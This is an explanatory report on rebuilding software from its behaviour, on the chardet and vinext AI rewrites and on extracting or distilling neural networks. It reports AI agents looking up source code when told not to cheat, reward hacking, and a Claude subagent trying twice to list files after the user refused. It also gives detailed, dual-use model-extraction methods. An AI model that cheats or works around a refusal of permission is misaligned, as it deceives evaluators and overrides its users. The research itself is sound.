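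The resulting compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. However, it relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and it had no reliable assembler or linker of its own, which are the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Even with its optimizations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC did with all optimizations off.

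Carlini's agents were aiming for task accuracy. Their compiler could produce different instructions from GCC's as long as the compiled programs worked, whereas a MirrorCode copy fails if it prints one different character. The experiment shows how much an oracle can help when a person designs a good way to use it, but it does not show that agents can duplicate GCC. ProgramBench also asks agents to rebuild a small C compiler, tinycc, without showing them any tests or having a person build such a test program. None of the nine models tested at launch fully rebuilt it.

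### Rebuilding or remembering?

The targets in all of these experiments have public source code or close public relatives, so the original may have been in a model's training data. General knowledge of how compilers or sequence tools work would also help a model copy a private program, but the model could not recall that program's code, because no outside model could have trained on it.

Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs that models had memorized them. The models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on programs that did, which suggests that memorization did not produce most of the successes. Memorization may still have helped, however. Well-known programs are more likely to be memorized and may also be larger and harder, so memorization could make them easier to rebuild but still too hard for the models.

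Yang and colleagues tried to prevent recall by making agents use a different language from the original's. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, as expected if they had relied partly on remembered code. But the scores of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%, and the other models' scores barely changed. The rule also raised the share of copies in Python from 36% to 51%, which may explain the rise, since some models may write better Python. Because the rule changed both the choice of language and the opportunity for recall, the results can't separate their effects.

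Using a new language doesn't prevent every kind of recall either. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) study *functional memorization*, in which a model reproduces the logic of code from its training data but the text looks quite different. They point out that checks for overlapping text miss it. A model that had memorized how gotree processes an evolutionary tree could write the same steps in Ada, and a search for matching lines would not detect the copying.

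The structure of the copies is some evidence that the models didn't recall whole programs. ProgramBench copies that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median of 1,173 lines and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. A model reproducing the original from memory would be unlikely to reorganize it that much, though it could still recall an important algorithm. Some of the copies are probably shorter because they leave features out.

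Vetto argues that a model may have been trained on a program and still be unable to recall it from a description of its behavior. The company compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. The comparison is plausible but only an analogy, and a model may recall a famous program from many other cues, including its name and help text, which the agent has access to.

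Agents also sometimes look up the original program's source code when they have internet access. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but told agents not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks for cheating by the three stronger models. Most of the violations were source code lookups. The judges often disagreed with one another, so these rates are rough. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that ProgramBench's team has since written about agents *reward hacking*, or getting points without doing the intended work, even while offline.

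Epoch AI expects the abilities it measured to carry over to code that no model has seen. That seems likely for conventional programs, because so much general knowledge transfers. The best test would use a private program, since agents could not rely on memory of its code. The owner would let agents run the program, then compare their copies with the original.

### Software that these tests leave out

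Both collections consist of programs whose behavior an examiner can record as text or files and check again later. ProgramBench includes a test only if the original program gives the same result every time, which excludes output that depends on chance, the current time or the order in which several processes finish. A copy of a card game, for example, should shuffle differently on each run, so an examiner would have to check whether its shuffles follow the right rules and probabilities. Language models are similarly hard to test, since many services give differently worded answers to the same question.

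Graphics need other methods because two images can look identical to a user but differ in many pixels. *GameReplica* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using agents that accept images as input to rebuild web games from the pixels on the screen.

Programs that depend on a network are also hard to test in a sealed sandbox. A mail server, for example, must handle slow connections, other companies' software and messages that arrive out of order. ProgramBench includes databases such as SQLite and DuckDB, but a database server that thousands of people use at once can fail in ways that a series of single commands will not reveal. The server's owner may also value the stored records more than the program, and a copy of the program does not include those records.

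Even for command-line tools, a perfect score doesn't measure speed or memory use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a copy could pass every test and run orders of magnitude slower than the original. This might not matter for a date converter, but few people would switch to a video converter that was so much slower.

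## What happened when developers rewrote real software this way?

In the early 1980s, several companies wanted to sell computers that could run software written for the IBM PC. They could buy most of the PC's parts from IBM's own suppliers, but IBM held the copyright on the BIOS, the built-in start-up software. IBM had printed the code in a technical manual. The companies needed a program that behaved exactly like IBM's and evidence that they hadn't copied it.

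PBS's *THE TELEVISION PROGRAM TRANSCRIPTS* describes how Compaq rewrote IBM's BIOS. An engineer studied IBM's code and wrote a specification by trial and error. Co-founder Rod Canion recalls that the specification had to be exact, which took a lot of detailed testing. Programmers who had never seen IBM's code then wrote the new BIOS from the specification. The job took 15 senior programmers several months and cost $1 million.

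Much of that cost came from keeping the two groups apart. Phoenix Technologies assigned the programming to an engineer whose experience was with another maker's processors, and recorded everything that passed between the two groups. It also took out $2 million of insurance against copyright suits. AI agents make the programming and testing far cheaper, but make it harder to guarantee that the groups stay separate.

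### chardet

Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a *copyleft* license, which lets anyone use the code but requires them to release modified versions on the same terms. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012, and it now has over 130 million downloads a month. Blanchard wanted it in Python's standard library, but the license prevented that, and in 2021 he lamented that there was no way to change the license (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, which Claude had rewritten in five days, under the MIT license. That license allows almost any use, including in closed products.

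Blanchard later published a detailed account of the rewrite, with transcripts. He began by typing a list of requirements on a phone. The new version had to keep chardet's name and public interface, contain no GPL or LGPL code, score well on the test data and run fast. Claude started in an empty repository, with instructions not to look at the existing code.

On the first day, one of Claude's *subagents*, helper agents that it starts for part of a job, tried to list the old project's files. Blanchard refused permission, and refused again when it tried another way. Claude did read some old files during the next few days, mostly because Blanchard asked it to:

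| Date | Old files Claude read | Why | What it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | charsets.py | Blanchard asked for it | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February | create_language_model.py and languages.py | Blanchard asked for them | Character substitutions, and which languages use which encodings |
| 26 February | \_\_init\_\_.py, from two old versions | Blanchard asked for a speed comparison | Names and types of options |
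| 27 February | universaldetector.py and \_\_init\_\_.py, in full | Subagents chose to | A threshold, a table of renamed encodings and default settings |

The last of these matters most, because universaldetector.py contains design ideas from the Mozilla code that Pilgrim had adapted. Claude had all 567 lines in its context while it wrote new code. In Blanchard's defense, Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier and was only adding support for old options. Blanchard also claims authorship of 510 of the 567 lines, based on the version-control record of who last changed each one. That record is weak evidence of authorship, since someone who only renamed a variable would be credited with the whole line.

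The new code looks very different from the old. JPlag, a plagiarism checker that ignores variable names and formatting, found an average similarity of 0.04% with version 6.0.0 and a maximum of 1.30%. The maximum is more informative than the average. Versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 have the same detection code, but their average similarity was only 3.3% because Blanchard had added so much other material. Their maximum was 80%. The new code's 1.30% maximum came from three short matches: import statements, standard command-line code and a false match between two unrelated lists.

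Even a low maximum similarity score doesn't show that the new program is independent of the original. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score low, yet most people would say that it derived from the original. The change in design is better evidence of independence, because a disguised translation would probably have kept more of the old structure. The old program ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each tracking its own confidence, while the new one puts the text through twelve steps that either give an answer or rule out candidates.

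Blanchard reports that the new version is 41 times faster, presumably than version 6.0.0, which processed 11 files a second. Version 5.2.0 processed 55 files a second, so the new version would be about eight times faster than that one.

Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected on the project's public issue tracker that the maintainers had no right to change the license. Pilgrim called the "complete rewrite" irrelevant because they had had "ample exposure" to the original code, and said that using a code generator gave them no extra rights. In a reply reproduced in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026), Blanchard conceded that there had been no strict separation. But Blanchard argued that separation is only a way to ensure that new code is independent, and that one can also check independence by measuring the result.

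Pilgrim was right that Blanchard and Claude had both been exposed to the old code. Blanchard had worked on it for more than a decade, and Claude could describe much of its design from memory. But Claude's description left out several detectors, got a confidence formula wrong and invented names for states that have none in the code. Blanchard takes these mistakes as a sign that the model could not reliably reproduce the source, which seems fair, but they do not rule out functional memorization.

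Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use that license and noted that nobody had identified copyrightable material that survived from earlier versions. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker thinks this analysis is probably right, although no court has yet ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite. Blanchard has since switched chardet to 0BSD, an even more permissive license, to avoid the question of whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-generated code.

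Based on the published evidence, the new chardet is probably independent of the original in text and design. But the rewrite is much weaker evidence that an agent can rebuild a program from behavior alone, because the person who wrote the requirements and the model that wrote the code had both been exposed to the original source code.

### vinext

Cloudflare, which hosts websites for other companies, had a commercial reason to copy Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Next.js comes from Vercel, a rival host, and its output is awkward to run elsewhere. Cloudflare had helped build a tool to convert that output, but changes in Next.js kept breaking it. Cloudflare had also tried once before to rebuild the framework. In February 2026, Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, announced a replacement called vinext in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*. Developers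 can run their existing Next.js code on vinext.

Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, then gave it one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and its tests, and when a test failed, Claude got the error message and tried again. The first commit was on 13 February, and basic page rendering worked that evening. By the next afternoon, vinext could display 10 of the 11 routes in a Next.js demonstration app. The project took less than a week and more than 800 sessions, and the tokens cost about $1,100.

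That price leaves out Faulkner's time and the work other people had already done. Vinext relies on Vite, an existing build tool, for some of the hardest parts, and some of its more than 2,000 tests come directly from the public Next.js suite. Faulkner credits good documentation, thorough tests, Vite and a capable model, and thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of them had been missing. The model also had more than black-box access, since Faulkner sometimes saw it look into the internals of Next.js to track down a bug.

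By Faulkner's count, vinext covered 94% of the Next.js 16 *API surface*, the features developers can call on. A covered feature can still behave differently from the Next.js version in unusual conditions. Vinext also could not yet prepare fixed pages in advance, as Next.js can. Cloudflare labeled it experimental, though one customer was already using it for a beta version of CIO.gov, a US government site.

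Security researchers soon found serious flaws in vinext. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports that the company's AI tool produced 45 findings overnight, and that a researcher confirmed 24 of them by hand and rated four critical. All four came from requests sharing data that vinext should have kept separate. When two people loaded pages at the same moment, one could receive the other's login session. The tests missed this because they sent only one request at a time.

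Another flaw let visitors skip a login check. In a web address, %61 can stand for the letter "a" and %25 for the percent sign, so /%2561dmin becomes /%61dmin when decoded once and /admin when decoded twice. Vinext decoded the address once, ran the site's login check, then decoded it again. The check ran on /%61dmin, which didn't match /admin, so the visitor reached the protected page. Next.js decodes the address once and uses the same result throughout.

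Third, Next.js keeps a response out of the shared cache if the request carries login details, but Hacktron says this rule is not documented or tested. Vinext had no such rule, so it could store one user's profile and serve it to everyone else. A builder working from the manual and tests would have had to think of trying two users in a row to catch this.

Vercel's chief executive, who posts as rauchg, also announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them critical. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes another review, which ran thousands of agents for 24 hours. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and the other two reviewers sell security or code-review tools, so all three had something to gain from the publicity. But Hacktron published working demonstrations and says Cloudflare's project fixed the issues.

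Next.js has had such faults too. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists flaws disclosed that May in Next.js and the React components it uses, including ways around middleware, the code that often does login checks. However, vinext launched without the protections that Next.js had gained through earlier attacks and repairs, except those that someone had recorded in a document or test.

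### Should owners close their tests?

If public tests make copying this much easier, a company might decide to hide them. Soon after Cloudflare's announcement, a joke issue on the public tracker of tldraw, a drawing-software company, proposed moving the company's tests to a private repository. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, first reported the proposal as a serious response to vinext, then corrected the post. Another joke issue proposed translating the source code into Traditional Chinese to protect it from AI agents.

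Steve Ruiz of tldraw said the company would not really do it because separate repositories would slow down development and the value of the business lay in making good product decisions. In June, Ruiz rebuilt the tests for one part of the software around a written specification of its behavior. tldraw's *devFreeze.test.ts* (2026), a public file from that work, labels each test with the rule it checks. These labels would help someone copying the software as much as they help tldraw's developers.

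The company does require customers to have a license key to use its software in production, and in January it stopped accepting outside code. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, gives a different reason for refusing outside code: too many poor AI-written contributions.

SQLite, a widely used database, has kept its most thorough tests private for many years. Its code is in the public domain, but SQLite's *TH3* explains that the TH3 test collection requires a paid license. TH3 exercises every branch in the core code in both directions. It also meets a stricter standard from aviation software, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The developers needed ten months of intense work to reach that standard.

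SQLite's developers hoped to pay for its development by selling TH3, their private test suite. "Nobody ever bought it," SQLite's creator Richard Hipp says in an interview quoted in Changelog's *How SQLite is tested*. Hipp still sees the tests as an advantage, because anyone who starts a rival version from the public code won't have them.

TH3 gives less protection against a rewrite from scratch, because SQLite also publishes 51,445 test cases and a copier can run the database itself to find the right answer for any new test. An agent can write those new tests, as one did for ProgramBench, although that agent could read the source code. Making a public test suite private would achieve even less, because people may have kept copies.

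Keeping tests private mainly harms people who weren't trying to copy anything. An outside contributor can't check whether a change breaks something, and has to wait for the owner to run the tests. A user who modifies SQLite or runs it on unusual hardware can't repeat the TH3 checks without a license. Most SQLite users lose little, because the developers run TH3 before every release, but they have to trust the results. For a project that depends on outside contributors, keeping the tests private would probably do more harm than the copying it prevents.

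The case for keeping tests private is stronger if the owner accepts no outside code and has never published the tests. A copier would then have to find the unusual cases without them. The vinext flaws suggest that the copier would miss some, which would harm the copy's users.

### What the copier still has to supply

A public test suite gives a copier much of what they need, because it records what the program should do and checks each attempt automatically. Someone still has to maintain the copy. Chardet's new code took five days to write, but Blanchard spent weeks fixing bugs in its support for old options. When Vercel fixes a flaw in Next.js, vinext's maintainers have to check whether their code has it too. Meeker argues that maintaining a separate version nearly always costs more than complying with an open-source license, and that getting people to trust that version is the harder problem.

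Blanchard avoided that problem by keeping the name. Users got the new chardet as an ordinary update, without having to choose it. His reason was that a new package would have reached only a fraction of them and left the rest with slower, less accurate software. Critics objected mainly to this reuse of the name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that independent code should have its own name, and that chardet's value lay in the trust its name had built up over twelve years. The same code released as "detectchar" would have started with no users, but Corbet expects it would also have caused much less of a stir.

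However, a trusted name may only delay competition. Businesses bought the first IBM PCs largely because of IBM's name, but Compaq sold 47,000 compatible machines in its first year by charging a little less. By the end of the 1980s, IBM had lost its dominant share of the market.

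## How much of a model's interior can be computed from its answers?

An agent that rebuilds gotree works out what the program does and writes different code to do it. But with some neural networks, an outsider can calculate the original's weights. This *exact extraction* treats each answer as an equation in which the weights are the unknowns. Unlike a distilled student, which develops its own weights, an exactly extracted copy is functionally equivalent to the original, apart from rounding.

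Researchers have extracted whole networks this way, but only small ones. From commercial language models they have recovered just the final layer.

### Solving for the weights of a simple model

The easiest target is *logistic regression*, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the *bias*, and converts the total t into a probability:

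p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Anyone who sees p can recover t, because t = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so Tramèr and colleagues needed only d + 1 answers to solve for them.

Suppose the model has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. Three queries are enough:

| Input | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
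|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | The bias is 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | The first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | The second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The attacker needs answers with enough digits to recover the weights accurately. If the service rounded to two decimal places, the same queries would give weights of about 1.95 and −0.98. If it returned only "yes" or "no", the attacker would see yes, yes and no, which countless other models would also produce.

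In their tests on logistic regression, Tramèr and colleagues used 41 queries on average and never more than 113. At Google's 2016 prices, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of inputs the model takes, not the amount of training data, so training on an expensive data set doesn't make a model harder to extract.

They also attacked a neural network with 2,225 unknowns and 20 *hidden neurons*, the units between the input and the output. Its equations could not be solved directly, so they searched for weights that fit 11,125 answers, using the same gradual adjustment that trains a model. The copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs. However, such a search can end with weights that fit most answers but don't match the original.

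### The points where a neuron switches on

Networks with more layers need a different method. Many of them use *ReLU* neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and a bias, pass on the total if it is positive, and output zero otherwise. As one input changes, the network's output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, which bends the line. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, calculated weights from these bends.

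Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x − y − 1), and the network multiplies the result by 3 and adds what other neurons contribute. The neuron switches on or off where 2x − y − 1 is zero, for example at x = 0.5, y = 0. An attacker who varies x around that point sees the slope of the output jump by 6. Varying y gives a jump of 3, so the weight on x is twice the size of the weight on y. Varying both together also gives a jump of 3. It would have been 9 if the weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs. The location of the bend then gives the bias.

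This leaves the overall scale of the weights unknown, which doesn't matter because the next layer can compensate for it. The attacker still has to work out which side of the bend each neuron is active on, since weights of 2 and −1 produce the same bend as −2 and 1. Once the first layer is solved, the attacker can calculate what reaches the second layer and repeat the process there.

Carlini and colleagues needed under an hour and about 3 million queries to extract a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. But the network had only one hidden layer, and their method had to search through combinations of signs, which took exponentially longer as the number of neurons grew.

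*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) presented a way to find the signs in polynomial time and reported extracting an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.2 million parameters in all. However, according to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), the experiment assumed that the attacker already knew the sizes of the weights and needed only their signs. In practice, attempts to recover the sizes had failed after about three layers.

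Liu and colleagues traced the breakdown to two causes. Bends from deeper layers can look like bends from the layer under attack, and the bends an attacker finds may not provide enough independent equations. They dealt with both problems and, at the Eurocrypt conference in 2026, presented the first polynomial-time attack to work from start to finish. It recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each. On 73% of the input space, the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's.

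### Extraction from labels alone

A service that returns only a label, such as "cat" or "dog", hides the slopes, but an attacker can still search for inputs where the label changes. These inputs form a boundary, which also bends where a neuron switches.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) used this idea on networks with up to 100,000 parameters, but finding the signs still took exponential time. A polynomial-time method followed in 2025. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) soon found exceptions where some neurons are on for every input.

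Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, gave the first complete demonstration on trained deep networks. Their copies matched the originals' labels on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this does not show how often they would agree on real pictures. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up one of the slowest steps by several orders of magnitude and applies it to LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s.

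The deepest networks that researchers have fully extracted are still very narrow:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Hidden layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Probabilities | 1 layer of 20 neurons | 2,225 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw output | 1 layer of 128 neurons | 100,480 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Raw output | 8 layers of 8 neurons | About 25,000 |
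| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Label only | 6 layers of 16 neurons | About 14,000 |

Most of the parameters in the two deep networks are in the first layer, because every pixel of the image has a weight for every neuron there. The remaining layers have fewer than 2,000 parameters in each network.

The attacks on ReLU networks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as inputs, and faces a model that calculates with high precision. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that existing methods mostly fail on networks whose layers get wider, and they partly solve this problem. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended extraction beyond ReLU to several other kinds of neuron, including the GELU and SiLU types common in language models. *Breaking TraintoDefend via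 Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack that defeats one defense based on training a network to resist extraction.

### The final layer of a language model

Language models violate most of these assumptions, but their last step is simple. The model turns a prompt into a list of numbers called a *hidden vector*, then multiplies it by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every possible next token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this step reveals.

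Consider a tiny model with four tokens and hidden vectors of two numbers. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker sees only the scores in the last three columns:

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| April | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Monday | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Friday | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

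In every row, the score for prompt 3 equals the score for prompt 2 minus the score for prompt 1. Scores for any further prompt would also be a mixture of the first two columns, because every two-number hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The *rank* is the largest number of columns you can pick so that none is a mixture of the others. Here it is 2, which equals the length of the hidden vector, called the *hidden width*. To find a real model's hidden width, the attacker collects outputs until new ones stop increasing the rank.

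The first two columns also contain a version of W. If the attacker takes them as the final layer, March gets the row (1, 3), April (2, 1), Monday (3, 4) and Friday (0, 5). These rows differ from the true ones, but the relations between tokens are correct. Monday, for example, is still the sum of March and April. In general, the attacker obtains W × G, where G is an unknown square matrix. This is called recovering the layer "up to a linear change of basis". Queries cannot determine G, because a matching change in the earlier layers would leave every output the same.

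Rounding errors make each new column look slightly independent of the rest, so Carlini and colleagues measured how much each additional direction contributed to the outputs and looked for a sudden drop. They tested this on open models whose widths they knew, and in five of six cases they were off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured a width of 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

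### From five probabilities to a full set of scores

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned all the scores. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a *logit bias*, a number added to the score of a chosen token, for example to discourage a particular word.

The attacker combined these two features by adding a large bias to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's usual first choice. Subtracting the known bias gave their original scores relative to that first choice. At four scores per query, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. Measuring only the width takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs scores for a number of tokens only slightly larger than the width.

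With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two of its older models, ada (width 1,024) for $4 and babbage (width 2,048) for $12. Measuring the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 for one version and $800 for another, and OpenAI confirmed that the results were exactly right. The researchers did not extract that model's final layer, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version.

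The exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed privately, was kept secret at the company's request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same leak and published an estimate of 4,096. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650 but chose 4,096 because developers usually make the width a power of two and because corrupted outputs would push the measurement up. Their estimate is plausible but less certain than the figure OpenAI confirmed.

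Finlayson and colleagues saw the leak partly as a benefit to customers. The set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature, so a customer could check which model a company is serving, or whether the company has changed it without notice.

The final layer is a small part of a large model. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its final layer has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is 0.4%. The width gives a rough idea of a model's overall size. Finlayson and colleagues guessed from GPT-3.5 Turbo's width that it used about 7 billion parameters at a time, but they did not think that knowing the width would help a competitor improve its own model.

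### What providers withheld afterwards

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. A provider can withhold log-probabilities, logit bias or the use of both together, and these choices give quite different protection.

If an API withholds log-probabilities but still lets users bias tokens, the attack still works but takes more queries. The attacker can raise the bias on a token until it becomes the model's first choice, and the bias needed equals the gap between that token's score and the original first choice's. For example, if a model gives 4 March a probability of 0.8 and 3 April a probability of 0.19, the second answer overtakes the first at a bias of about 1.44. The best attack of this kind that Carlini and colleagues tried took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the API also returned log-probabilities.

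This extra cost can fall once someone has worked out the set of possible outputs, because a number of scores equal to the model's width is then enough to calculate all the others. Finlayson and colleagues point out that one person could do the expensive first stage and publish the result for everyone else.

Removing the logit bias is much more effective. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as making a model answer in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with an option to ban tokens outright, which would stop their attack and preserve some of those uses. A provider could also keep both features but refuse requests that use them together.

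APIs for newer models have tended to return less information. In 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accepted neither a logit bias nor requests for log-probabilities, and Anthropic's API did not offer log-probabilities. These settings vary by model, and providers can change them at any time, so the 2024 prices are for an attack on APIs that no longer exist in that form.

If an API returns only text, the attacker has to estimate probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. They would need about 150,000 samples to estimate the probability of 0.19 for 3 April with a standard error of 0.001. A token with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in that many samples. The rank calculation needs accurate scores for thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely, so sampling is far too inefficient.

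### Why the earlier layers are harder

Better access to the scores would not be enough to extract the rest of the model. The rank calculation works because W acts linearly on the hidden vector. The prompt first passes through many nonlinear layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending their attack to those layers.

The methods for ReLU networks handle nonlinear layers, but they depend on changing an input by a tiny amount and checking whether the slope of the output changes suddenly. A prompt can only change by whole tokens, so its writer can't move a thousandth of the way from "March" to "April". Production models also calculate with fewer digits, so rounding can hide the small differences these methods measure.

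Research in 2026 overcame some of these problems under artificial conditions. A language model is largely a stack of *transformer blocks*. Each block has an attention step, in which several "heads" combine information from different tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes the result. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* showed how to recover a single attention head, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* did the same for an isolated feed-forward step.

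In December, Zheng, Chen and Dong extracted a complete transformer block with eight attention heads and just over a million parameters (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, 2026). They needed fewer than half a million queries because each answer contained 256 numbers. The attack also worked at 16-bit precision. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the copy's output differed from the original's by up to 0.8%, while at 64 bits the difference was negligible.

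An error of 0.8% might be harmless in one block, but it could grow as the output passes through dozens of others. Zheng and colleagues also describe an attack from November 2026 that extracts several blocks at once. It has worked only on small synthetic models that used 128-bit arithmetic and returned the internal vector for every token.

The block that Zheng and colleagues attacked was also synthetic, and had no mechanism for tracking the order of tokens. More importantly, the attacker could feed it any vectors and see the raw vector that came out. Customers of a language model send tokens and receive text, or at most some probabilities. Extracting a whole commercial model would require both a much more revealing API and a way to separate the effects of many blocks. Researchers may soon solve the second problem, since they went from extracting a single attention head to extracting a complete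 block within a year. Zheng and colleagues also report that AI contributed substantially to their paper.

Exact extraction is a more immediate threat to small models that return raw numbers. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that their attack also applies to *secure inference*, which uses encryption during the calculation to hide the customer's input from the company and the company's weights from the customer. The customer still receives the answers, and for a small ReLU network those can be enough to calculate the weights.

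## How does training on a model's answers copy its abilities?

Distillation avoids the difficulty of exact extraction because it does not try to find the teacher's weights. The student can have a different size and architecture.

### From prompts to a trained student

A copier chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers, filters them and trains the student on what is left. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fully documented a small example in *s1*. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and sent each to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which at the time returned its reasoning trace as well as its answer.

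Removing failed requests and badly formatted text left 51,581 examples. The team then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models, no larger than the one they would later train, could already answer, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favoring long traces. They *fine-tuned* Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, by continuing its training on the chosen examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

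The filter did not require answers to be correct, and an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the final 1,000 correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the others because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

Good prompts can be harder to get than answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) got prompts in two ways. For a narrow training set, they started with ten factual questions and answers and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar pairs. For a broad set, they collected ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so they didn't have to query the model.

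### Learning from probabilities or from text

Write p(v) for the teacher's probability that the next token is v, and q(v) for the student's. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named, the student minimizes the *cross-entropy* between the two, added up over every token in the vocabulary:

−Σ p(v) ln q(v)

The training loss is smallest when the student's probabilities, q, equal the teacher's, p. For the date 03/04/2025, the teacher might give 0.8 to 4 March, 0.19 to 3 April and 0.01 to some other reading, and training pushes the student toward all three numbers. Hinton and colleagues also divided every logit by a *temperature* T before computing the probabilities. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07, so the less likely readings have more influence on the student.

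The other objective uses only the teacher's text. At each position, the student minimizes −ln q(v) for the token that appears there. If the teacher wrote "4 March", the text doesn't show that "3 April" was its second most likely answer. When T is 1, the two objectives agree only when averaged over many answers sampled for the same prompt.

Outsiders generally have to train on the text of a model's answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that commercial APIs do not return the information that the original distillation method needs. Some have offered log-probabilities, but only for the most likely tokens. Even a full set would be awkward to use, because two models often split text into different tokens. A developer that distills its own model can avoid both problems.

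A student can learn from a teacher's probabilities about things that are missing from its own training examples. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a student's training set of handwritten digits. After they corrected the student's general tendency to predict "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had presumably learned about them from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. The teacher's top answers alone would have given the student almost none of this information.

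### Using the teacher to grade and to set tasks

A teacher can also help a student without giving it answers to imitate. In *reinforcement learning*, the student attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can grade arithmetic or code. For an essay or a research plan, the copier can ask a strong model to apply a scoring rubric. The same model can write new problems, with solutions and tests. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers have used Claude in all of these ways.

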